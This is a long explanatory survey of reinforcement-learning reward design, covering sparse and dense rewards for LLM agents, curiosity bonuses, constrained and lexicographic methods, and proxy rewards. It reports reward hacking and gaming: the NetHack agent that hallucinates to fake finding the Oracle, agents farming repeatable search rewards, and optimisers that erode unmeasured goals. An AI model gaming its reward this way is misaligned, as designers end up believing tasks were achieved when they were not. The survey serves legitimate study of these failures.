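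Imitation probably explains why the success-only reward did so well. The imitation-trained 7B model already succeeded on 19.7 per cent of test requests. If every request were equally hard, about 83 per cent of its groups of eight would have contained both a success and a failure, compared with 44 per cent for the smallest model. Before imitation, none of the models succeeded on more than 0.1 per cent of requests, so a success-only reward would have given them almost nothing to learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether partial credit helps with a reward the agent hardly ever earns.

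Partial credit may have helped the 3B model learn the easy checks but left it somewhat worse at the harder ones. With the dense reward, it passed 97.6 per cent of commonsense checks, more than with any other reward. But it met only 64.8 per cent of user constraints, compared with 68.8 per cent under the partly sparse reward and 67.6 per cent under the dense-to-sparse one.

If the dense reward's five parts count equally, the model trained on it would have averaged 3.40 on the test requests and the dense-to-sparse model 3.47, so the dense reward did not favour this result. A plan that passes every commonsense check and two of three constraints earns 2.67, and meeting the last constraint adds 2.33. The agent also can't collect partial credit twice, because the score depends only on the final plan. If the difference between the two models isn't just chance, the easy checks probably interfered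 with learning the harder ones. At 7B, the dense reward gave the best results on both user constraints and overall success.

Other training choices mattered more than the reward. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model with the dense-to-sparse reward, its success rate was 25.9 per cent if they used only difficult requests and 49.9 per cent if they mixed easy, medium and difficult ones. On the smallest model, with the partly sparse reward, replacing GRPO with an algorithm that starts extra attempts where the model is uncertain raised success from 30.1 to 37.5 per cent. This algorithm didn't help the larger models.

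Wu and colleagues also tested the agents outside travel planning, on seven sets of factual questions that the agents could answer by searching Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| All scores (dense) | 24.3% | 31.6% | 36.7% |
| All-or-nothing points (partly sparse) | 25.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
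| Success only | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| Dense to sparse | 16.9% | 35.0% | 41.1% |

On the 7B model, the dense reward gave the best travel plans and the worst answers to these questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor answers to an overly dense reward, which makes the model overfit to travel planning. However, the success-only reward, which gives no partial credit, also reduced accuracy at 7B. At 3B the two rewards tied, and at 1.5B the dense reward did better. Nearly half of the dense reward's drop at 7B came from one of the seven question sets, Bamboogle, where accuracy fell from 53.6 to 37.6 per cent. The partly sparse reward is the only one that improved on imitation at every size without a large loss in travel planning.

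Some newer agents receive rewards during the task. According to Wu and colleagues, one method gives a research agent a partial bonus for finding key names and facts, and another uses a language model to judge each action of a travel-planning agent. Such rewards can recreate the bicycle problem if the agent can earn them repeatedly. Suppose each approved search earns 0.1 and a successful plan earns 1. With nine searches and a good plan, the agent earns 1.9. If it may make 60 searches, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, it can earn 6 without writing a plan. Rewarding only searches that find new information would reduce this incentive, but the designer would have to detect when a search repeats an earlier one.

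### Curiosity bonuses

Designers can reward progress only if they have some idea of which states lead to the goal. When they don't, they can use exploration bonuses, often called curiosity bonuses. These helped agents find the goal in MysteryPath, but they can also draw an agent away from a task it could have learned without them.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a maze with task rewards along the top and unexplored squares everywhere. The agent earns a steady curiosity bonus by moving along the bottom corridor, so it may settle for that route even though the task rewards are easy to find.

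One study compared agents trained with and without a widely used curiosity bonus on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the agent with the bonus did much better. In *James Bond*, the agent trained on the game's score alone far outperformed the one with the bonus, so the score wasn't too hard to learn from by itself. It is harder to tell whether the bonus changed which policy was best or only slowed learning, because the bonus shrinks as the agent sees more of the game, which changes the combined reward.

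Their remedy, EIPO, trains two policies. One maximises the task reward alone. The other maximises the task reward plus the curiosity bonus, but must earn as much task reward as the first. EIPO enforces this constraint through a multiplier α, which is never negative. The curious policy's reward at each step is

(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity bonus,

and the algorithm updates α by

α ← α − β(J_curious − J_task),

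where J_curious and J_task are the two policies' task returns and β is the step size. Suppose the curious policy earns 10, the task-only policy earns 30 and β is 0.05. Then α rises by 1, and the curious policy puts more weight on the task. If the curious policy earns more than the other, α falls and curiosity gets relatively more weight.

The two policies take turns playing, and both learn from what the current player does, because running both for every update would use twice as much experience. They switch when the training objective stops improving, which worked better than switching after every update. Chen and colleagues also estimate the difference between the two policies' task returns from one policy's experience. This estimate is reliable only while the policies behave similarly.

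EIPO matched the better of the two ordinary agents on both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *James Bond*, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across 61 games. The method suits *Montezuma's Revenge* because the task-only policy earns almost nothing there, so the curious policy can easily match it and still explore freely.

Designers can also try to make curiosity bonuses meet the conditions of Ng and colleagues' theorem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts them into a potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how an earlier method for converting arbitrary rewards was found to have a flaw: it can change the best policy. The researchers who found the flaw proposed gradually reducing the extra reward to zero, so that the agent finishes training on the original task.

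All these methods protect the task reward, which may itself be a flawed proxy. Motif, a 2023 study by Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, used a language model to choose between paired messages from the dungeon game NetHack, then trained a dense reward on those choices. An agent trained on this reward alone earned a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

In another NetHack task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the task reward with the language model's reward, the agent learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations. It then waited near other monsters until one looked like the Oracle, which was enough to earn the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, because the two rewards led to bad behaviour only when combined.

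The dense reward didn't crowd out the rare one here, and it probably kept the agent alive and exploring long enough to find a flaw in how the task measured success. An agent trained with Chen and colleagues' constraint could also have learned to exploit this flaw, since doing so earns the full task reward.

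## Ways to give the important objective priority

A weighted sum makes rewards interchangeable, so enough saved energy can always make up for lost distance. Under Chen and colleagues' constraint on curiosity, however, no amount of curiosity bonus could make up for falling short on the task. Designers can use the same kind of constraint to protect any reward they consider more important.

Suppose a walking robot can learn four policies, with these returns.

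| Policy | Distance | Energy | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stroll | 40 | −15 | 12.5 |
| Walk | 60 | −40 | 10 |
| Sprint | 65 | −90 | −12.5 |

With equal weights on distance and energy use, strolling is best. If the designer requires a distance of at least 50 and then minimizes energy use, walking is best. If distance comes first and energy use only breaks ties, sprinting is best. Unlike potential-based shaping, giving an objective priority can change which policy is best.

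### Protecting task rewards from penalties

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) leaves the rewards as they are and changes how the agent combines the updates from each channel. Its algorithm, GCR-PPO, is a version of PPO for robots. The designer sorts the channels into task rewards, such as following a commanded speed, and regularisers, which are mostly penalties that keep the motion smooth and economical. The critic has a separate output for each channel, so the algorithm can calculate each channel's advantage and gradient separately. It divides all the advantages by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes.

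When a regulariser's gradient g_R conflicts with a task gradient g_T (their dot product is negative), GCR-PPO replaces g_R with

g_R − (g_R · g_T / ‖g_T‖²) g_T,

which removes the part that opposes the task. The task gradient stays the same. If two task rewards conflict, or two regularisers, the algorithm treats them equally.

Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the energy gradient is (−3, 4). Their sum is (−2, 4), so an ordinary update would make the task worse. GCR-PPO changes the energy gradient to (0, 4), and the sum becomes (1, 4). The task now improves as fast as it would alone, and the robot still learns to save energy.

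The projection also changes where training ends. If the task and energy gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel, and an ordinary agent stops at its best compromise. GCR-PPO removes the energy gradient entirely and keeps improving the task. In the example with four policies, it would tend towards sprinting, whatever weight the designer gave to energy.

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 tasks from the robot simulator IsaacLab, with ten seeds each. GCR-PPO scored higher on ten tasks, and the average gain was 4.6 per cent. Most of that gain came from two tasks, in which the reward rose from 277 to 330 for a running humanoid and from 23 to 33 for a two-legged robot called Digit. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was 0.6 per cent. The reported p-value for scoring higher on ten of 13 tasks is 0.046, but it comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would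 give 0.09.

The gains were larger on tasks where more pairs of gradients conflicted. On the humanoid, GCR-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO on the same combined reward, so ordinary PPO had not found the best policy for that reward. But giving the task rewards priority doesn't seem to explain the gains, because a version that resolved conflicts without prioritising any channel gained 4.8 per cent on the 13 tasks, slightly more than the full method.

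Priority did matter on two harder sets of tasks, in which a humanoid had to either run or throw a ball while earning bonuses for style, such as keeping its hips at a certain height. GCR-PPO beat PPO on all 74 versions of the running task, with an average gain of 79.7 per cent, compared with 30.5 per cent without priority. On the throwing task, it beat PPO on 73 of 99 versions, with an average gain of 2.6 per cent. Without priority, it did 65 per cent worse than PPO on average.

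These percentages are hard to interpret. Munn and colleagues divide each gain by the average of the two scores. When both scores are positive, the result can't exceed 200 per cent, but they report gains of up to 542 per cent, so some scores must have been negative. The method made training iterations up to 54 per cent slower, and its results varied more between seeds.

### Constraints and multipliers

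A designer who doesn't want the robot to sprint can state how much distance is enough. Choosing weights to get this result is hard, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) showed in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time. It also had to stay off lava and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many of the seven worked. With two requirements, two of the 49 combinations produced a good policy, and with all three, none of the 343 did.

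Constrained reinforcement learning takes limits as input instead of weights. Let J be the return on the main reward, C_k the rate of unwanted behaviour k, and d_k the highest rate the designer allows. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest J that respects every limit. It uses a function called the Lagrangian,

L = J − Σ λ_k (C_k − d_k),

in which each multiplier λ_k acts as a penalty weight. The policy's updates raise L. After each batch, the algorithm also updates the multipliers by

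λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(C_k − d_k)),

where η is the step size. Suppose the limit on lava is 1 per cent and η is 1. If the agent spends 11 per cent of its time in lava, the multiplier rises by 0.1 per update. Once the agent stays off lava completely, the multiplier falls by 0.01 per update, and the main reward regains influence.

The designer has to know which rates are acceptable and achievable, but not how the rewards compare in size. A minimum works the same way, with the signs reversed.

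Constraints can also crowd out the main reward. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, their agent satisfied all of them but didn't learn to reach the goal. They then added a constraint requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes, and it learned to reach the goal while respecting the other limits.

In these experiments, the multipliers and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1. Each multiplier was

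λ_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …],

where the algorithm adjusts the z values and a₀ belongs to the main reward. Several unmet constraints can then leave the main reward with almost no weight. If a₀ is 0 and five constraints each have a z of 2, the main reward's weight is 0.026.

This was a problem because the main reward included a dense reward for moving towards the goal, which helped the agent find it. Roy and colleagues therefore let the main reward use the success constraint's multiplier whenever that was larger than its own, and the agent learned the task much faster. In the same example, adding a success constraint with a z of 2 would give the main reward a weight of 0.163.

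The comparison with fixed weights is not quite fair, because each run in the weight search had 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints had 10 million. It is also unclear why the fixed weights failed. There may have been no combination in the search that made the desired behaviour the best policy, or large penalties from the start may have kept the agent from discovering that behaviour. Training a new agent with the final multipliers as fixed weights could help distinguish between these explanations.

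*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that GRPO's normalisation distorts multipliers in the same way that it distorts fixed weights. For example, if the responses in a group differ only on one constraint, raising that constraint's multiplier changes nothing in that group.

Girgis and colleagues normalise each signal separately and then apply the multipliers, as GDPO does with fixed weights. They report that this kept agents closer to their limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and maths problems, without hurting task performance. They also argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the combined reward changes the balance between the other objectives. This division can shift influence from some groups to others, but it can't change the balance within a group, because every term there has the same divisor.

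A designer can also limit a proxy with a constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) set thresholds for the separate reward models used to train a language model, so that it would not over-optimise any of them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first train language models on the proxy alone and compare their proxy scores with scores from a more trusted evaluator. From this comparison they find the critical score, beyond which a higher proxy score no longer means a better model. They then train a model to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model. To find the critical score, the designer still needs some of the trusted evaluations that the proxy was meant to replace.

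### A strict order of importance

Lexicographic methods require the designer to know only which objective matters more, not what level of it is achievable. The agent maximises the reward for the more important objective and uses the other reward only to choose among policies that do this equally well.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that chooses actions by ranking the rewards in order of priority. For each reward, the agent estimates the future return from every action. It keeps the actions whose estimates for the first reward are within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks the one with the highest estimate for the second. The tolerance is necessary because estimates are never exact, and without it the second reward would hardly ever affect the choice.

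For rare, delayed rewards, the tolerance has to be very small. Suppose an agent is 300 steps from a goal worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.99. Setting off now is worth 0.0490, and waiting for one step first is worth 0.0486. If the tolerance is 0.001, both actions are within it, and an energy reward will favour waiting. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it never sets off, even though the goal has strict priority.

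Skalse and colleagues prove that their method learns the right policy if the tolerance is smaller than every difference between the true values of two actions, but they acknowledge that designers usually can't know in advance whether it is. For any larger tolerance τ, they prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1−γ). In the example this limit is 0.1, about twice what the goal is worth, so an agent could ignore the goal and still be within the limit. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that some earlier lexicographic methods also failed to reach the goal state.

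For agents that train a policy directly, Skalse and colleagues turn the priority order into a constraint. The algorithm improves the first objective and records the level it reaches, so the designer doesn't have to choose a threshold. It then improves the second objective more slowly, with a multiplier that rises whenever the first falls more than τ below that level.

Both kinds of agent were tested on tasks where safety came first. In a grid world with unsafe squares, the agent that chose actions by their estimated values was the safest but earned no reward. The two lexicographic agents that directly trained a policy earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the alternatives.

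In another task, a car had to cross a busy junction, and avoiding collisions took priority over reaching the destination. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a random driver, but the agents still learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, though a designer might disagree because the agents improved only on the less important objective. Since none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions, this was probably too hard to learn even as the only objective.

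A threshold on an episode's total reward can make rewards sparser. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider an agent that should maximise one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. The second objective's total may pass the threshold and later fall below it. So if the agent receives only a single number, they argue, the designer has to wait until the end of the episode to calculate it, which turns two dense rewards into one sparse reward. They recommend giving the agent both rewards and the rule for combining them.

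### Rare interactions on a short-video platform

Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) used a related method in a product at the video company Kuaishou. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* describes how they trained an agent to choose which video a user sees next. The platform's main goal was watch time, which every view produces. Users interact with videos much less often. In a public dataset of 68 million views, they liked 1.6 per cent of the videos and commented on 0.24 per cent.

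In the first stage, the agent learns a separate policy for each type of interaction, using only that reward. In the second, it learns to maximise watch time while staying close to the first-stage policies. With one interaction policy π₂, the ideal update is

π(video) ∝ π₂(video) × exp(A/λ),

where A is the video's advantage in watch time and λ is the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy chooses video X 60 per cent of the time and video Y 40 per cent, and Y's watch-time advantage is higher by 1. With λ = 10, the new policy chooses Y 42 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, it chooses Y 64 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.1, almost always.

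The designers choose λ by hand and use the same value for every interaction. Because the algorithm doesn't adjust λ towards a target, it can't guarantee any particular number of shares or comments. In offline tests, interactions fell when the constraint was too weak or too strong.

Cai and colleagues then ran a live test on a popular short-video platform. They trained the agents for a couple of days and measured their performance over one day. The table shows the change from the platform's default ranking model. The researchers consider changes of 0.1 per cent in watch time and 1 per cent in interactions statistically significant.

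| Training | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of watch time and interactions | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only (first stage) | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Two stages | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage policy did better than the weighted-sum policy on all four measures, so it would have had a higher weighted sum with any positive weight on interactions. The choice of weights therefore doesn't explain why the weighted-sum agent neglected interactions. The agent trained on interactions alone raised shares by 5 per cent, so the interaction reward was not too hard to learn either. Both results suggest that watch time crowded out interactions.

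This evidence is unusual because it comes from a real product, but it has limits. The difference in watch time between the two policies was not significant, and a day's totals differ from the discounted rewards the agents trained on. The two-stage agent also had an extra round of training.

Cai and colleagues attribute the problem to using one critic to predict frequent and rare rewards together. Their offline results only partly support this. The rarest signal was users marking a video as one they hate. With one critic, the weighted-sum agent received 28 per cent more of these marks than the original recommendations, but with a separate critic for each reward it received 8 per cent fewer. Likes, comments and watch time were all slightly lower with separate critics than with one.

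The method protects rare rewards but doesn't put them first, since watch time remains the main goal. It also depends on the platform's size. Only 0.24 per cent of the views in the dataset led to a comment, but that still gave about 164,000 examples.

### When the agent never earns the reward

A robot that has never reached its goal has no examples of success, and none of these methods can supply them. Suppose a constraint requires the robot to succeed in 99 per cent of episodes, but it never does. With a step size of 0.01, the constraint's multiplier rises by 0.0099 per update and reaches 99 after 10,000 updates. But the success reward is 0 in every episode, so it contributes 99 × 0 = 0 to the policy's update.

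| Method | What the designer must supply | What happens if the agent never earns the goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Priority between gradients | Which rewards belong to the task | The goal has no gradient to protect, so the penalties act in full |
| Constraint with a multiplier | A required level | The multiplier keeps rising, without teaching the agent how to reach the goal |
| Lexicographic order | A ranking and a tolerance | All actions tie on the first reward, so the second decides |
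| Two-stage training | The rewards to protect and the strength of the constraint | The first-stage policy learns nothing useful |

A rising multiplier can also destabilize training. Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, then replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. An ordinary multiplier grew so large that the critic's errors grew sharply and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when the weights had to add up to 1.

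This normalisation may also help the agent find a rare goal. As the multiplier for success rises, the weights on the other constraints must fall, so penalties that discourage exploration have less effect. The agent still has to find the goal by chance or by following a denser reward towards it.

When a multiplier keeps rising, the designer can at least see that the agent isn't meeting the constraint. A lexicographic agent can fail less visibly. If it has never reached the goal, the level it recorded for the first objective is 0, and it can meet that level by standing still, so the multiplier never rises and training appears to have gone well.

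Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof for the action-choosing method by assuming that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent can't do that in a real training run, so a designer has to solve the exploration problem, for example with shaping or easier starting positions, before a priority rule can protect the goal.

### Whether one number can express a priority

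Researchers also disagree about whether agents need separate rewards. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

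"Reward is Enough" accepts that an agent may have several objectives but says that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Its strongest argument is that a method that can maximise any single reward also covers the special cases, whereas a method designed for one kind of multi-objective problem may not work on others.

Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations are not enough, because some compromises are not the best choice under any weights, as in Deep Sea Treasure. They also see the pebble collector as a warning about powerful agents pursuing one simple goal without limit. Their strongest argument is that people's priorities may shift. An agent trained on a single reward number would then have to learn a new policy from new rewards, while one that has learned the return on each objective separately could apply the new priorities to what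 it already knows.

They acknowledge that learning separate returns takes more computation. Their agent also combines the rewards into one number in the end, using a rule that represents the user's preferences, so part of the disagreement is about whether to combine them before or after the agent learns.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a single reward can express. They define a goal as a preference between possible histories of events, or between lotteries over such histories. It has to meet five conditions:

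- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

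They prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if it can be represented by a reward for each step, with a discount factor that may vary between steps.

The first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. The designer gives each history h a utility u(h), and after each step t pays the change,

u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode, which partly answers the objection about thresholds. If missing a threshold lowers utility by 100, the agent can receive 100 as soon as it passes the threshold, and lose 100 if it falls below it again, instead of waiting until the end of the episode. This still requires keeping track of the running total.

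Even a very simple task can require a reward that depends on past actions. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. If a reward that ignores the past makes both orders optimal, then left and right must be equally good at each junction, so turning left twice is optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind, and gives efficient algorithms for finding one when it exists.

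Limits on averages fail the independence condition, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery robot may have collisions on at most 1 per cent of days. Driving slowly earns a reward of 5 a day with no collisions, and driving fast earns 10 but causes collisions on 2 per cent of days. Slow driving is better, because fast driving breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot stays in the garage on half of all days. Fast driving then causes collisions on only 1 per cent of days, so it becomes better.

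A defender of single rewards can fairly object that days in the garage shouldn't make fast driving acceptable. A designer might answer that many real limits, such as a permitted accident rate, apply to averages. Bowling and colleagues prove that anyone who wants such a limit has to give up at least one of the conditions, but their proof doesn't settle which side is right.

A strict order of importance fails the continuity condition, which requires an outcome ranked between two others to be exactly as good as some random mixture of them. Suppose reaching the goal always matters more than saving energy. The best outcome is reaching the goal using little energy, the second is reaching it using a lot, and the worst is saving energy without reaching it. Any mixture of the best and worst outcomes has some chance of missing the goal, and even a tiny chance makes the mixture worse than the second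 outcome.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts that a single reward can express every goal must also accept that any two goals can be compared and that all goals can be measured on a common scale.

A designer can often get the effect of a strict order from a single weighted reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on the first objective gives the same best policy. If the second-best policy on the first objective scores 0.01 below the best, and energy returns differ by at most 40 between policies, any weight above 4,000 is large enough. But the designer would have to know these differences, and with such unequal weights the agent might learn very little about saving energy.

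Even a single reward that expresses the goal perfectly may be too hard to learn from, as in the deep sea problem.

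## What this means for rewards that stand in for goals

In most of the experiments above, the rare reward correctly measured something the designer wanted. The half-cheetah's delayed total was the real reward for moving forwards, and an agent in MysteryPath earned its point only by reaching the goal. Many goals have no such measure. A video platform can count comments, but it can't directly observe whether people spent their time well. If a goal has no reward channel, the designer can't raise its weight or protect its gradient. Whether the goal is met then depends on what the agent does while pursuing the rewards it does receive.

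### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics feared that teachers would neglect these to prepare students for the tests.

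Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school pays α per unit of effort on basic skills, which the test scores reveal, and can't measure anything else. The teacher adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it. Some of the work is also satisfying, so the teacher does some of both even for a fixed wage. One cost function with these features is

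C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂,

where the last two terms represent the satisfaction and k sets how the tasks interact. The teacher then chooses the efforts that solve t₁ + kt₂ = 6 + α and t₂ + kt₁ = 6.

| Interaction between tasks | Effort with no bonus (basic, higher-order) | Effort with a bonus of 3 (basic, higher-order) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| k = 0 | 6, 6 | 9, 6 |
| k = −0.5 | 12, 12 | 16, 14 |

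The bonus draws effort away from higher-order thinking only when k is positive, which means that work on one task makes work on the other harder. The general condition is C₁₂ > 0, where C₁₂ is the change in the marginal cost of one task when effort on the other rises. If preparing lessons in basic skills made lessons in higher-order thinking easier to prepare, the same bonus would improve both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best rate of pay. If an extra unit of effort is worth B₁ to the school on basic skills and B₂ on higher-order thinking, and the test has no measurement error, the best rate is

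α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂,

where C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of higher-order teaching rises with effort on it. With k = 0.5 and B₁ = 2, the school should pay 1 if B₂ is also 2, and nothing if B₂ is 4. Above that, it should pay less for higher test scores, even though the scores are accurate and basic skills are valuable. The school can encourage the unmeasured task only by weakening the reward for the measured one.

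In a more extreme case, the burden of the work depends only on total effort. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a homeowner should pay a fixed wage, even to a builder who doesn't mind risk, if the job is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail.

Objectives often compete for a reinforcement learning agent's limited steps or tokens, much as tasks compete for a worker's limited energy. The theory assumes that workers respond perfectly to their pay, so it describes problems caused by a combined reward that favours the proxy, not by an agent's failure to learn.

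The fixed wage is harder to copy, because an agent trained from scratch learns nothing from a constant reward. A pretrained language model is more like the teacher, because it already does useful things that nobody is currently rewarding. A weaker proxy reward may leave more of that behaviour in place.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend that employers divide tasks between workers by how easy the tasks are to measure, with strong incentives for the worker whose tasks are easy to measure and weaker ones for the other. They note that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected task. Similarly, a designer could train one model on the measurable task and leave the rest to people, or remove the actions that let an agent collect the proxy reward at the goal's expense.

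### Goals the reward leaves out

The teacher still cared somewhat about higher-order thinking, which limited the harm the pay scheme could do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser that gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the reward covers only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The optimiser gradually changes the world to make its proxy reward as high as it can.

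The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement because the other two are harder to measure. The table uses a made-up starting point and shows one route the system could take.

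| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and utility rise together, because the platform has plenty of diversity and well-being and little revenue. After the midpoint, further gains in the proxy reduce utility. A designer who tested the system only before the midpoint would conclude that the reward worked.

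Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad, meaning that utility eventually falls below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above it must be closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

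For example, suppose revenue a and well-being w can add up to at most 10, and utility is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ʷ, so each further drop in either one lowers utility by more than the last. At a = w = 5, utility is about −0.01. If a system maximises revenue at the expense of well-being, utility falls to about −1 at a = 10 and w = 0, then to about −148 at a = 15 and w = −5. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, utility would stop falling at about −1.

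The loss in the recommendation example is smaller than the theorem implies, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the theorem's conditions. The example squares each value, so negative values use up resources too. An optimiser therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below 0, which limits the loss.

The theorem doesn't involve learning or the timing of rewards, but it helps explain the effect of heavy discounting. Discounting can shrink the value of a reward at the end of a long episode so much that, at the start, the reward is almost an omitted attribute, even though the designer included it.

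One remedy is to make the optimiser hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in the true goal, provided the proxy values the included attributes correctly. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.

Another remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this takes. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being. The proxy should therefore reward revenue and engagement at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop optimizing.

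Rewarding the attributes to which utility is most sensitive provably raises utility for small enough changes, if the optimiser doesn't destroy resources for no benefit. Without that condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to turn the optimiser off immediately. The method also requires someone to judge how much each attribute currently matters, including attributes that are too difficult to include in the reward.

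### When more optimisation lowers the true reward

A reward can include every objective but weight them incorrectly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) call this misweighting in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In their traffic example, the true reward combines commuting time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. A misweighted proxy combines the same two quantities in different proportions. They distinguish misweighting from using the wrong quantity to measure a concept and from measuring the right quantity in only part of the environment.

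Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxy rewards in four environments, trained agents on them and checked the results against the true reward. They also looked for sudden changes in behaviour as the models became more capable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that most of the nine proxies led to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Because Pan and colleagues constructed the proxies by hand, this result doesn't show how often an ordinary imperfect reward goes wrong.

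Goodhart's law, in its popular form, says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Karwowski and colleagues tried to estimate how often this happens, using small gridworlds, random environments and branching trees. In each one, they generated two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make a series of proxies. As they optimised each proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments.

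That figure includes every drop, however small, and random rewards may not resemble the ones designers write. But Karwowski and colleagues computed the policies with an exact planning method, so the drops occurred because the proxies rewarded worse behaviour, not because of poor exploration or noisy training.

Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of each of these counts multiplied by the corresponding reward. The possible counts form a shape with flat sides, and the reward is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then along that side.

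Suppose a recommender can show at most two good videos and five clickbait videos per session. The proxy reward is 1 for each video of either kind, because both get clicks. The true reward is 1 for a good video and −0.5 for clickbait. If the session starts with no videos, the steepest way to increase clicks is to add both kinds equally, which raises the true reward from 0 to 1 by the time there are two of each. After that, the recommender can only gain clicks by adding clickbait, and the true reward falls to −0.5 when it reaches five clickbait videos.

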